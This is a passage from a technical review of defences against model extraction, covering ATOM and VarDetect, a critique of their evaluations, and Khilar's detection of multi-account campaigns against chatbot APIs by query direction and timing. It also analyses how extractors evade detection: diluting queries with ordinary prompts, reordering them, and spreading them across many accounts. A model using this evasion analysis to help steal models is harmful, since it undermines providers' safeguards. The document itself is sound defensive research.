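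Even for this kind of decision, learning doesn't always beat a hand-made rule. *Alert* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 30 early-classification datasets. Each step of waiting reduced the learner's reward by the increase in the delay penalty, and a wrong classification reduced it further. When both methods received only the classifier's confidence, the hand-made rule won on almost 85% of the datasets at one setting of the penalties. With more inputs, the learned rules roughly matched the hand-made ones.

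Renault and colleagues' best learned rule combined the inputs of several hand-made rules. It performed best overall when errors on the rarer class cost 100 times as much as other errors and the cost of delay grew exponentially. With equal error costs and a steadily growing cost of delay, there was no significant difference. They say that their results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

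For model extraction, a suitable reward would probably penalize delay heavily at first and less later on. In Krishna and colleagues' sentiment experiment, a tenth of the queries was enough for a nearly complete copy, so an early answer can help an extractor far more than a late one. ATOM's reward instead applies the same delay penalty to every query, and the exponential penalty in the *Alert* experiments rises most steeply at the end.

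### Training against an opponent who responds

In the 2021 intrusion experiments, the attacker followed a fixed sequence of actions. Hammar and Stadler point out in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) that most earlier work on reinforcement learning for network defence also used fixed attackers, so little was known about how the learned defences would perform against an attacker who adapts to them.

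They modelled the problem as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker decides when to start and stop an intrusion and sees everything the defender sees, including the defender's past actions. The defender sees only alerts and has a limited number of responses, each carrying a larger penalty for the defender than the last. Both sides learn by playing each other repeatedly, and the defender looks for a strategy that works even against the attacker's best response.

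A provider could set up a similar game, with responses ranging from slowing an account down to blocking it. But Hammar and Stadler's attacker chooses only the timing of the intrusion and carries it out in a fixed way. An extractor also chooses what to ask, which makes the game much larger. The defence could fail against strategies that the simulated extractor doesn't use.

ATOM appears to be the only published detector that uses reinforcement learning to judge whether a user is extracting a model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) doesn't list reinforcement learning among the main approaches to detection. But Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) used deep reinforcement learning to train an extractor in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*.

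Several defences treat extraction as a contest between two strategies, but they change what the extractor receives instead of deciding who is an extractor. *BODAME* (2021) and *MISLEADER* (2025) use bilevel optimisation, which places one optimisation problem inside another. In *BODAME*, the extractor guesses the model as well as possible from the answers, and the provider plans its defence around that guess. *MISLEADER* serves users a combination of several distilled models and doesn't assume that an extractor's queries look unusual. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) analyses how the extractor's choice of queries interacts with the provider's choice of altered answers.

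In *Let Them Steal* (2026), the extractor has a limited number of queries, and the provider can't block or slow down any of them. Instead, the provider tries to control which part of the model's knowledge each answer reveals, so that the extractor uses up its queries on parts that matter less. This avoids wrongly flagging anyone, but ordinary customers may also receive altered answers unless the provider can tell them apart from extractors.

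## Do the experiments show that order matters?

Cheng and colleagues tested ATOM on five public graphs. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are citation networks of 2,708, 3,327 and 19,717 research papers, while Cornell and Wisconsin are networks of 183 and 251 web pages. Each simulated extractor knew between 1% and 15% of a graph's nodes and used AGE, GRAIN or IGP to choose its queries. Budgets ranged from 35 to 500 queries but had to be smaller than the part of the graph the extractor could reach, which rules out any budget above 140 on Cornell.

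The table shows F1 scores, in percent, after the detectors had read a quarter, half, three quarters and all of each test history. The first number in each cell is ATOM's score, and the second is the best score of any competitor.

| Graph | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wisconsin | 34.9 / 30.7 | 49.8 / 54.6 | 74.1 / 56.3 | 81.5 / 75.8 |
| Cornell | 28.1 / 28.9 | 49.2 / 38.3 | 69.3 / 72.4 | 89.7 / 81.8 |
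| Cora | 27.1 / 26.9 | 45.3 / 37.0 | 77.5 / 65.7 | 86.9 / 82.2 |
| CiteSeer | 34.6 / 29.5 | 40.3 / 46.5 | 60.5 / 50.0 | 78.9 / 70.1 |
| PubMed | 25.5 / 29.7 | 35.5 / 49.2 | 71.9 / 61.4 | 83.2 / 79.5 |

### Complete histories

On complete histories, ATOM beat the best competitor by 4 to 9 points. It was also more consistent across graphs. TimesNet came closest on Cornell and Cora, with scores of about 82, but scored only 59 to 67 on the other three. However, ATOM's lead on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed was smaller than the standard deviation of the best competitor's score.

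The best competitor on every graph was a model that reads queries in order, while the simple network that ignores order scored 24 to 57. This gap may not be due to order, because the simple network received only the mean and maximum of each feature, which don't capture how many queries there were, how widely they were spread or whether they formed clusters. A fairer order-free competitor would process each query's embedding separately, add up the results and classify the total. It could learn both the number of queries and their distribution.

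The simple network's scores are also suspiciously low. If half the test users are extractors, flagging everyone gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 67. The network scored lower than that on all five graphs.

Another comparison suggests that something other than order had a large effect. ATOM scored 49 to 58 with an LSTM and 72 to 85 with a standard GRU. The two networks are similar and both read the queries in order, yet the gap between them was 15 to 36 points. The gap may come from tuning or from other differences between the two versions, but it makes it hard to attribute the simple network's poor results to its not using the order of the queries.

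### Partial histories

A competitor scored higher than ATOM in six of the fifteen comparisons on partial histories, although Cheng and colleagues write that ATOM outperforms every competitor at each stage. Their claim does hold on Cora. On PubMed, VarDetect, which ignores order within its window, scored highest after a quarter and after half of the queries. On Cornell, even the simple network that ignores order scored slightly higher than ATOM after a quarter. Most of the early scores have standard deviations of 6 to 12 points, so the small differences mean little.

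VarDetect's scores need some caution too. On complete Wisconsin histories, the paper reports a recall of 43.3% and an F1 score of 64.3, but even perfect precision would give an F1 score of only 60.4 at that recall. VarDetect can also answer "uncertain", and the paper doesn't explain how it counted those answers.

The low early scores are a practical problem because an extractor may get most of what they want early on. When Zhao and colleagues tested other attacks on graph models, one family improved quickly up to about half of the largest budget and then levelled off. After half of the queries, ATOM's F1 score was between 35 and 50. The ATOM paper doesn't report how good the surrogates were by then, so it is unclear how much theft the detector would have prevented.

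### What the ablations measure

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. The table shows the F1 scores of the complete detector and of three reduced versions.

| Graph | Complete ATOM | No difference encoding | No k-core factor | No feedback matrix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wisconsin | 81.5 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Cornell | 89.7 | 85.2 | 61.9 | 61.3 |
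| Cora | 86.9 | 80.6 | 67.9 | 81.5 |
| CiteSeer | 78.9 | 72.0 | 60.9 | 74.7 |
| PubMed | 83.2 | 75.5 | 54.8 | 79.9 |

Removing the differences between consecutive queries lowered ATOM's score by 4 to 8 points. Removing the k-core factor, which reflects a node's position in the graph, lowered it by 8 to 28 points. The k-core factor therefore contributed more than the differences on every graph, although the two were almost equal on Wisconsin. A detector that ignores query order could use the k-core factor just as well, because ATOM calculates it separately for each query.

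The k-core factor added a surprising 28 points on PubMed, even though it lengthens an embedding by at most 12% to 46% at the λ values where ATOM did best (about 0.5 to 1). Cheng and colleagues give no standard deviations for the ablations, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Another reason to suspect this is that removing the feedback matrix lowered the score by 3 to 6 points on four graphs but by 28 on Cornell.

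None of these versions ignores order. Without the difference encoding, ATOM's GRU still reads the queries one after another and can learn to compare them. The 4 to 8 points therefore measure the benefit of calculating the differences in advance, and the benefit of order could be larger or smaller.

### Who counts as an extractor?

According to the paper's appendix, Cheng and colleagues generated the query histories with the simulated attacks rather than collecting them from real customers. They labelled a history as an extractor's if it was long and produced a surrogate with fidelity above 0.65, and as a legitimate user's if it was short or if fidelity was below 0.2. The appendix doesn't define "short" or describe any other source of ordinary histories. Long histories with fidelity between 0.2 and 0.65 fit neither label, and leaving them out would make the task easier.

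The "legitimate users" therefore appear to be extraction runs that were short or unsuccessful. A detector trained on these labels can do well by learning how long a history is, or how useful its queries are for building a copy. A provider can't infer what the user intended from either. An incompetent extractor would count as legitimate, and a customer who queried 400 varied nodes for an honest project could count as an extractor.

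History length probably matters most on PubMed, whose papers fall into three classes. A surrogate that guessed at random would agree with the victim model about a third of the time, so hardly any run should have fidelity below 0.2. Nearly all the legitimate users' histories on PubMed must therefore be short. If the cutoff between short and long were 100 queries, a rule that flagged every account at its 100th query would classify almost all the PubMed histories correctly without looking at the content of the queries.

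A GRU can learn to count roughly, for example by increasing one entry of its memory with each query. Counting would also explain why ATOM's scores start low and rise steeply, since the first quarter of a 400-query extraction is only 100 queries long and so resembles a short history. But the scores would also rise if ATOM were accumulating real evidence of extraction, so we can't tell from the rise alone which explanation is right.

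Some early verdicts may have been impossible to get right. If AGE's scores stay fixed during a run, two extractors who use it on the same part of a graph, one with a budget of 35 queries and the other with 400, will start with the same 35 highest-scoring queries. One history would be labelled legitimate and the other an extractor's, but no detector could tell them apart from those 35 queries alone.

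More basically, this test can't show that order is necessary, because shuffling a history changes neither its length nor the set of answers on which the extractor trains the surrogate. Fidelity therefore stays the same apart from random variation in training, and the correct label depends almost entirely on the pool. A provider could in principle get nearly every label right without using order, by training a surrogate on each user's queries and measuring its fidelity, much as the early monitor for decision trees did. Order might still help a small network predict the label sooner or with less computation.

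### How many false alarms?

Cheng and colleagues report F1 scores and recall but no false-positive rates. If both scores refer to extractors, precision was roughly 73% to 84%. On Cora, for example, ATOM had a recall of 93.7% and an F1 score of 86.9, which implies a precision of about 81%.

The paper says that legitimate histories were included for balance but gives no counts. If the Cora test had equal numbers of extractors and legitimate users, ATOM would flag about 94 of every 100 extractors and 22 of every 100 legitimate users. On the invented service described at the beginning, with 100 extractors among 10,000 accounts, the same error rates would produce about 2,170 false alarms, and only about 4% of the flagged accounts would belong to extractors.

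This estimate could be wrong in either direction for real customers. People with ordinary questions might look less like extractors than failed extraction runs do, but they also behave in ways the simulation doesn't include. For example, a customer might test a language model on a standard set of questions before buying access. Khilar simulated groups of accounts doing this with a well-known set of maths problems. These groups set off one order-free monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as the study's simulated extraction campaigns did.

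The test sets also seem to have been small. On Wisconsin, the recall of each of the six time-series models is a multiple of 1/140, which is what ten runs with 14 extractors each would produce. ATOM's recall there was 90.9%, or 10/11, which isn't a multiple of 1/140, so ATOM was probably tested on a different set of histories, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### The shuffling test

One can measure the value of order directly by training the same detector twice, once on the original histories and once on shuffled copies. Each version is tested on the kind of history it was trained on. Shuffling keeps a history's length and pool of queries the same, so both versions can use those clues. If the version trained on the original histories detects more extractors at the same false-positive rate, the improvement comes from order.

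In the earlier two-topic example, shuffling the queries would cut the detection rate from 94% to about 0.2%, while in the product example it would make no difference.

In *Does It Look Sequential?*, Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024) applied a simpler version of this test to 15 datasets common in recommendation research, where models predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. They trained models on the original histories, then measured how often the correct next item was among the top ten predictions before and after shuffling the test histories. For a GRU model, this rate fell from 20.4% to 1.1% on a set of music-listening histories. On Foursquare, a record of places people visited, it was 10.8% both before and after shuffling. On Yelp, a set of reviews used in 19% of the surveyed papers, it fell only from 3.7% to 3.4%. A dataset can therefore be popular for testing sequence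 models even though the order of its sequences hardly matters.

Research on detecting faults from computer logs has produced similar results. On a widely used set of logs from a file-storage system, *ContraLog* (2026) found that which messages occurred mattered more than their order. Removing a message raised the anomaly score more than moving it did. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024) cites a review which concluded that sophisticated detectors are unnecessary for the common log datasets.

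#### Details that can spoil the test

Retraining on shuffled data avoids the weakness of the *SafeDream* comparison, in which the shuffled conversations were unfamiliar to the models. *MambaTG* (2026), which predicts future links in changing networks, runs separate experiments with shuffling during training, during testing and during both. In the training experiment, it shuffles each history once and uses that order throughout. A new shuffle in every round of training would give the model more varied data, which could improve its performance for reasons unrelated to order.

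That experiment also moves each event's timestamp along with the event, so a detector that reads timestamps could use them to restore the original order. To test whether order matters to such a detector, the experiment would have to keep the timestamps in place or leave them out.

Padding can also distort a shuffling test. Researchers often add zeros to the end of short histories to make them all the same length. *Local Order Matters* (2026) tries to recognise which website someone is visiting from the pattern of encrypted traffic. An earlier version of its test shuffled the padding into the real data, which changed more than the order. The corrected version shuffles only the real data and then retrains the model. Shuffling still destroys several kinds of order at once, so the test can show that order matters but not which pattern the model used.

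#### A version for model extraction

For model extraction, the ordinary histories should come from real users and keep their original order. The extractors should choose queries based on real answers from the victim model. Each extractor should be matched with ordinary users whose histories are equally long. Otherwise, both versions of the detector could score so highly by using length that order would add little. It would also help to have the extractors choose from the same kinds of questions that ordinary users ask, so that the detector can't identify them by subject matter.

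The researchers should set each version's threshold on separate ordinary histories, at a false-positive rate such as 0.1%, and compare how many extractors each version catches after 50, 100 or 500 queries. Measuring detection after a percentage of a history is less useful, because a provider doesn't know how many more queries a user will send. The MMD test or the network that adds up separate query scores could serve as the baseline that ignores order.

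Demonstrating such a low false-positive rate requires testing many ordinary users. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent accounts, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 accounts without a false alarm. Several windows from the same account don't count as independent evidence. Khilar makes the same point about windows from the same week of traffic. Zero false alarms in 960 windows from 24 weeks showed only that the rate was below about 12%, whereas treating the windows as independent would have given a limit of 0.3%.

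The provider shouldn't use shuffled histories to set the threshold for the version that reads the original order. Ordinary users also have habits, such as staying on a subject or working through a list. Shuffling erases these habits, so with that threshold the provider could mistake them for signs of extraction in real traffic. Khilar similarly avoided shuffling accounts or queries because it would have erased the coordination that naturally exists among ordinary users.

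### Has anyone run this test?

Nobody appears to have published this test for a model extraction detector, or an independent replication of ATOM. Cheng and colleagues published ATOM in 2025 at KDD, a data-mining conference, and their public code page lists the same results and no later version. With the code, it would be fairly easy to shuffle the existing histories and retrain the detector. That would show whether ATOM uses order on its own data, but the problem with the labels would remain. Cheng and colleagues say that large sets of real queries would reflect attacks more accurately than their simulations.

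Real histories of ordinary users are already available for language models. Khilar used a public log of about a million chatbot messages, collected over 56 weeks from 98,331 anonymised internet addresses. An address isn't exactly the same as a customer account, and chatbot users may behave differently from companies that use an API, but the log preserves the order in which people asked their questions. Khilar's detectors didn't use that order, and Khilar lists timing among the features not tested. Liu and colleagues also left monitoring over time to future work, and didn't include ATOM among the six methods they compared with their own.

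*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) comes closer to showing whether order matters, because it tests an order-based check separately from an order-free one. The paper's attack uses an image generator to produce realistic queries and searches for images on which the victim model is uncertain. The order-free check compares the victim model's answer with those of several smaller models. The order-based check calculates the change from each query's embedding to the next and measures whether successive changes point in the same direction. On photographs in ten classes, the attack's reported success rate was 84.9% without a defence, 55.4% with the order-free check, 41.2% with the order-based check and 21.6% with both.

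These figures suggest that order can help, but the explanation for them is doubtful. Thesia and Suthar assume that ordinary users send independent queries and that the changes in embedding from one query to the next therefore have unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0. For independent queries from the same distribution, the average should be about −0.5, because each query's embedding is added in the change into it and subtracted in the change out of it. A large move in one direction therefore tends to be followed by a move back.

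The same calculation applies to much of the attack. For each promising image, the extractor sends a group of random variations around it, and the changes within the group should also tend to reverse direction. It is unclear, then, why the check would find steady movement in one direction in this extractor's queries. Thesia and Suthar didn't repeat the test with shuffled queries, which would have shown whether the detections depended on order.

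## What happens when the extractor adapts or uses many accounts?

Most of the extractors in these experiments don't try to avoid detection. ATOM's simulated extractors choose nodes based on the graph and the victim model, but none changes its queries to avoid ATOM. A real extractor who expects a detector has good reason to do that. From here on, "adaptive extractor" means one who responds to the detector.

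*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) points out that several kinds of machine-learning defence worked against fixed attackers and later failed against attackers who adapted. It argues that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies how many queries the attacker can send, how many distinct inputs it has, and what the interface lets it send and see. Its example is a defence that alters a language model's answers to make them worse training material. The original evaluation assumed that the extractor would train on the answers unchanged. Some simple cleaning of the answers before training raised the copy's accuracy well above the published figure. A claim about a detector should also specify what the extractor knows about the detector and how many accounts the extractor controls.

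### Adapting within one account

Liu and colleagues evaluated their order-free MMD test against two extractors who knew about it and chose queries that would score lower on it. The victim model classified the sentiment of film reviews.

| Extractor | Detected at a 5% share | Detected at 10% or more | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignores the detector | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
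| Adaptive, version A | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Adaptive, version B | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Guessing between two sentiments gives about 50% accuracy, so the surrogate lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing when the extractor adapted. The fall in detection is less certain. If each rate comes from 50 windows, as in the main experiments, the test flagged 42 windows without adaptation and 35 or 39 with it, differences that chance alone could produce. Liu and colleagues tried only one attack on one task, and they expect that an extractor with a larger pool of possible queries could do better.

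Diluting the extraction with ordinary queries also costs money, but sometimes not much. If only 5% of the queries serve the extraction, the extractor sends 19 ordinary queries for every useful one. In Krishna and colleagues' sentiment experiment, about 6,700 queries were enough for a good copy. Diluting them to 5% would raise the total to about 135,000 queries, costing around $125 at the prices they used. Long answers from a large language model cost far more, so the cost of dilution might matter there.

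Pal and colleagues ran a similar test on VarDetect. It caught every extractor whose useful queries made up 15% of their traffic, except one who sent natural photographs to the traffic-sign model, whom it caught at 25%. On the clothing model, extractors at a 5% share escaped. Pal and colleagues conclude that VarDetect multiplies the number of queries an extractor needs by 4 to 6.67. Those factors correspond to the 25% and 15% shares, at which VarDetect still caught the extractor. Escaping therefore takes more queries, and at a 5% share the factor is 20.

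The result also depends on the alarm threshold, which the paper gives as 0.25 in one place and 0.5 in another. In a separate experiment, a threshold of 0.25 raised alarms on two of the three models when ordinary users submitted images of related classes that were not in the training data.

Pal and colleagues then gave an extractor full access to the network that VarDetect uses to encode images. The extractor repeatedly altered its images to make their encodings look ordinary, but it never succeeded. This is encouraging, but they tried only one optimisation method on one handwritten-digit model, and a better method might have worked.

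Mei and colleagues approach the problem from the extractor's supplies. Suppose ADD lets a window pass if at least x% of its images look ordinary, and the extractor has H such images. With a window of N queries, the number of queries that can pass undetected, including the ordinary-looking ones, is at most

H × min(N, ⌈100/x⌉),

where the brackets mean rounding up. This covers the arrangement of queries that Mei and colleagues consider best for the extractor. If x is 10 and the extractor has 1,000 ordinary-looking images, it can get 10,000 queries past a window of 16, but only 5,000 past a window of 5. A smaller window therefore limits evasion, though it also makes the detector's statistics less reliable. Reusing the same images, or slightly altered copies, would create clusters of near-identical embeddings that the provider could look for.

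The limit is useful only if ordinary-looking data are scarce, as they may be for a specialised image model but not for a chatbot.

Nobody appears to have run comparable tests on ATOM or any other sequence detector for model extraction. Evading one might harm an extractor's surrogate less than evading the MMD test did, at least if the extractor prepared its queries in advance. It could then reorder them without changing the surrogate's training data, whereas changing which queries it sends makes the surrogate worse. A random order can still give an extractor away, as the two-topic example showed, so it would have to imitate how ordinary users order their queries. An active learner has less freedom to reorder its queries because it chooses each one using earlier answers.

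### Could a detector withstand every extractor?

Cryptographers have asked whether a provider could prove that its detector works against all extractors with realistic computing power. In *Covert Learning* (2021), Ran Canetti and Ari Karchmer studied a learner that queries a function while an eavesdropper sees every query and answer. They showed that, for some classes of functions, the learner can hide from the eavesdropper both what it is trying to learn and what it finds out.

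Karchmer applied this to model extraction in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2022). An observational defence statistically analyses a client's queries to detect extraction. It is complete if it lets ordinary clients use the model freely, and sound if it stops every efficient extractor. Karchmer proved that no efficient observational defence can be both complete and sound for models that a moderately sized decision tree can compute.

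The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. The problem is to recover a hidden string of bits from many random linear equations, some of which have wrong answers, and nobody knows a fast way to solve it. An efficient program could tell the extractor's queries from random inputs only if it could also solve this problem. The detector must therefore treat the extractor like an ordinary client who sends random inputs.

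This result also applies to sequence detectors, because the whole list of queries looks random, including its order. The extractor doesn't need earlier answers to choose its queries. The earlier limit for one user required the extractor's histories to match an ordinary user's distribution exactly, but this result only requires that no efficient detector can find the difference.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but we can infer little from it about any particular service. In the proof, ordinary clients send independent random bit strings. Real chatbot customers don't, so a stream of queries that looked perfectly random would stand out. The proof also concerns simple models and doesn't give a practical way to copy a large language model without being noticed.

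### Why splitting a campaign works

An extractor with many accounts can spread its queries so that no account builds up a long history that has to look ordinary. If the five queries of the earlier binary search come from five accounts, each account has only one query, so no account has a sequence to analyze.

Splitting also weakens the link between the queries that remain on each account. In the reverse of the two-topic example, ordinary users choose topics at random, while the extractor stays on topic with probability 0.8. If the extractor uses one account, each step supplies 0.193 nats of evidence, and the provider reaches a likelihood ratio of 1,000 after about 36 steps. If it rotates its queries through ten accounts, consecutive queries on the same account were ten steps apart in the original sequence, and their correlation is only 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006. The evidence per step is roughly half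 the square of that correlation, or 0.000018 nats. Each account would have to send about 380,000 queries before the provider reached the same ratio.

A provider that knows which accounts belong together can recover all the original evidence by merging their queries in order of arrival. ATOM keeps a separate memory for each user and has no way to do this.

Real extraction campaigns vary in how many queries they send through each account. Khilar cites two that Anthropic reported in September 2026. The largest sent more than 151 million requests in three months through more than 3,500 accounts, or several hundred a day from each. Another forwarded almost 300,000 requests from customers in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day from each. At that rate, a detector that needs 31 queries from an account would have taken more than five days to collect them, even if every query had supplied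 full evidence.

### Looking for groups of accounts

Khilar used public chatbot logs to study what a provider can still learn from queries when payment and network data no longer link the accounts. In each test week, Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 colluding ones. Together they sent about 1,640 queries, and each sent about as many as an ordinary account, so volume alone could not reveal them. Their prompts came from sources such as a public dataset of maths problems. Khilar counted a detection only if the alarm went off when the colluding accounts were present but not when they were absent.

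In the weeks used to develop the detectors, monitors that judged one account at a time caught the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. Liu and colleagues' MMD test, applied to all the week's traffic together, caught the maths campaign in 60% of weeks. Khilar had set the test's threshold to raise false alarms in 1% of ordinary weeks, but it raised them in 11.6%. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, the false alarm rate was 0.3% of windows. Part of the difference is probably because real traffic changes from week to week, while windows drawn at random from a fixed dataset don't.

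Khilar's own tests look for accounts that deviate from normal traffic in the same way. They summarise each account's topics as a list of numbers and subtract what the previous four weeks' traffic would predict. Let y_i be the resulting deviation for account i. A test called hollowed selection compares accounts through

r_ij = (y_i · y_j) / (‖y_i‖ ‖y_j‖),

the cosine of the angle between two deviations, after removing the average deviation that all accounts share that week. It depends on their direction but not their size. If two accounts have deviations (3, 4) and (1.5, 2), the cosine is 1, even though one deviation is half as long as the other. Mixing ordinary prompts into an account shortens its deviation but leaves it pointing roughly the same way.

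Hollowed selection selects the group of accounts that point most strongly in a common direction. It then gives the group a "two-scale" score, which is high if the queries concentrate on a subject without containing many near-duplicates. Two other tests use the same score but select accounts differently. The plain two-scale test also considers the size of the deviations, and multi-outlier selection scores up to 20 candidate groups.

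After finishing the design, Khilar ran the tests once on 17 later weeks not used in it. The table shows the percentage of weeks in which each test detected the campaign.

| Test | False alarms | Maths problems only | Half ordinary prompts | Closest to ordinary traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-scale | 1.8 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Hollowed selection | 1.9 | 100 | 57 | 4 |
| Multi-outlier selection | 1.9 | 97 | 0 | 0 |

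Simple campaigns are therefore detectable even when every account looks ordinary on its own. Only the hollowed selection test still worked against campaigns that mixed in ordinary prompts. It caught 89% of them when a different model produced the embeddings, and 96% when the weekly populations were larger. No test reliably caught campaigns that resembled ordinary traffic as closely as possible.

### The benign-coordination barrier

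Ordinary users also form groups. Many students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. A monitor that searches for the most coordinated group will find one every week, whether or not anyone is extracting the model.

Khilar calls the resulting limit the benign-coordination barrier. Suppose a detector gives each group of accounts G a score ψ(G). The barrier is the lowest threshold that the highest-scoring ordinary group stays at or below in a share 1 − α of weeks:

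B_α = min{ τ : Pr₀( max ψ(G) ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − α },

where the maximum runs over all groups of ordinary accounts. The detector catches a campaign only if the campaign scores above B_α. If the most coordinated ordinary group scores above 3.2 in one week out of a hundred, a provider that accepts 1% false alarms has to set its threshold near 3.2. It will then miss a campaign that scores 3.0, however unusual that campaign looks beside an average group of users.

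The barrier depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen an attack, but it changes as that traffic changes. Khilar compared the strongest shared direction among real accounts with the strongest one after shuffling queries between accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. In a separate simulation with 100 accounts, adding about one tight cluster of ordinary users per window cut detection from 100% to zero.

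Judged by their queries alone, teams that evaluate models from several accounts look like a campaign to extract the same ability. In the later weeks, hollowed selection flagged every simulated team that worked through a maths test from ten accounts, and 34% of those that used three. Evaluations that covered many subjects set off the two-scale test in only 2% to 7% of weeks.

Khilar designed the two-scale score to recognise artificially generated training data, but further tests showed that it does not work that way. In one comparison, it caught 94% of campaigns that used maths questions written by people and 79% of those that used generated ones. It detects a group of accounts moving together towards a subject that ordinary users rarely ask about, and extraction is only one reason this can happen.

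### When colluding accounts are rare

In the populations behind these results, between 14% and 50% of accounts were colluding. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 colluders would make up only 0.05%. Khilar therefore kept the campaign the same size and added ordinary accounts from different weeks of the year. The table shows how often the two-scale test caught the campaign. Khilar set these thresholds using the ordinary test windows, which a provider couldn't do in practice.

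| Accounts | Share colluding | Campaigns caught | Campaigns caught if told which accounts collude |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows that the queries still contained the evidence. The test failed because it selected the wrong accounts. Multi-outlier selection largely solved this for simple campaigns, catching at least 93% of them at every size. But when Khilar set its threshold from past data, as a provider would have to, the best version raised false alarms 5% of the time instead of 1%. At colluder shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms near the intended rate and caught many campaigns.

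Detection improves greatly when some of the colluders are already known. When Khilar revealed 30% of the colluding accounts and the size of the campaign, the same comparison of directions recovered 96% to 100% of all the colluders in populations of up to 10,000.

### What the extractor gives up

To measure how much evading detection reduces an extractor's gain, Khilar trained a small language model on the prompts and answers that each campaign would have collected. The model initially scored 3.5% on a maths test. After 3,000 queries, a campaign that made no attempt to hide had raised the score by 10.4 percentage points, and one that mixed in ordinary prompts had raised it by 7.6. The best campaign that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4 points, 42% of the gain made without hiding.

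That is a substantial loss, but the evidence comes from one small model, one test with 400 problems, and two runs. The loss also depends on what the surrogate already knows. Another model that was already better at maths gained 9.8 points from 100 queries and nothing more from 900. For that model, mixing in ordinary prompts caused no measurable loss. An extractor that only needs to bring out an ability the surrogate already has can keep its campaign small and inconspicuous.

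Khilar also derives how much an extractor could hide from an ideal monitor that knows which accounts to watch. If ordinary users ask useful questions with probability p, an extractor who sends n queries can add only about

√(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

useful ones before the monitor has enough evidence. With the log's 1.48% share of maths questions, a twelve-week campaign of 19,680 queries would include about 291 of them anyway, and the extractor could add about 51. Because of the square root, quadrupling the length of the campaign only doubles this number. A provider that doesn't know which accounts to watch is in a much weaker position.

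Even successful detection may come late. The two-scale test typically caught the simple maths campaign in its first week, but by then the surrogate had gained 8.8 points. A stricter version, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, took three weeks. By that time the gain had reached 12.7 points, about four fifths of what 10,000 queries would have given.

The most serious weakness was that the detectors learn what is normal from a history that can include extraction queries. When a campaign grew gradually during the calibration weeks, the detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection and from 89% to zero for multi-outlier selection. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when extraction queries entered their reference data.

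### Linking accounts by timing

The timing of queries may show which accounts belong together when the queries alone can't. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the times when each request arrives and its answer ends. A campaign usually runs several "workers", programs that send a request, wait for the whole answer and then send the next. A separate program, the dispatcher, chooses the account for each request.

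Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts and take the next account on a list each time. No more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and the number stays nearly constant, because a worker that finishes on one account soon starts on another. Forty independent users would produce much larger swings. If X_i is the number of requests in progress on account i and N is the total, the ratio

R = Var(N) / Σ_i Var(X_i)

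is 1 for independent accounts. When M accounts share workers that are each busy a fraction p of the time, and the dispatcher picks accounts at random, it is (1 − p)/(1 − p/M). For workers that are busy 80% of the time and 40 accounts, this gives 0.2/0.98 ≈ 0.20.

When a dispatcher works through a list of accounts, those next to each other on the list tend to be busy at the same time, because one starts shortly after the other, while accounts far apart rarely overlap. Khilar could use these correlations to work out the order of the list. In a live test with 742 accounts, the method found all 40 accounts in one such campaign and ordered them correctly. An investigator could use that order to predict which account the campaign will use next.

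#### Finding the rest of a campaign

The method is most useful when another alarm has already identified a few of a group's accounts. It then ranks all other accounts by how well their timing fits that of the known ones. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, it ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for four patterns of sharing. The AUC was 0.64 to 0.81 for patterns in which a worker stays with one account for some time, and 0.72 for accounts used in strict rotation.

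Khilar repeated the test on three hours of records from a public AI platform. Each hour had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. The campaigns were simulated, but the other accounts were real. The AUC for the same four patterns was 0.94 to 1.00, which is strong evidence that the method works outside the laboratory. A high rank is still only a reason to investigate an account, because unrelated accounts can rank highly too. With an AUC of 0.94 and 3,000 unrelated accounts, about 180 of them would, on average, rank above a campaign account.

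Searching all accounts, with none known in advance, was much harder, and the method failed to find the planted rotating group in any of the three hours of the platform's records. It did find a real group of 46 accounts, nearly all using the same model, that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. If a dispatcher had assigned the requests at random, the counts would have had a standard deviation of about 14, so counts this even almost certainly come from a rotation.

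#### Shared machinery and purpose

Nobody outside the platform knows who runs those 46 accounts or why. They may belong to a legitimate reseller. One of the four patterns with the best results was a simulated company that spread its own work over ten accounts, and the method expanded that group with an AUC of 1.00 in the live test. Timing can show that accounts share software, but evidence of what the software is for has to come from the alarm that identified the first accounts.

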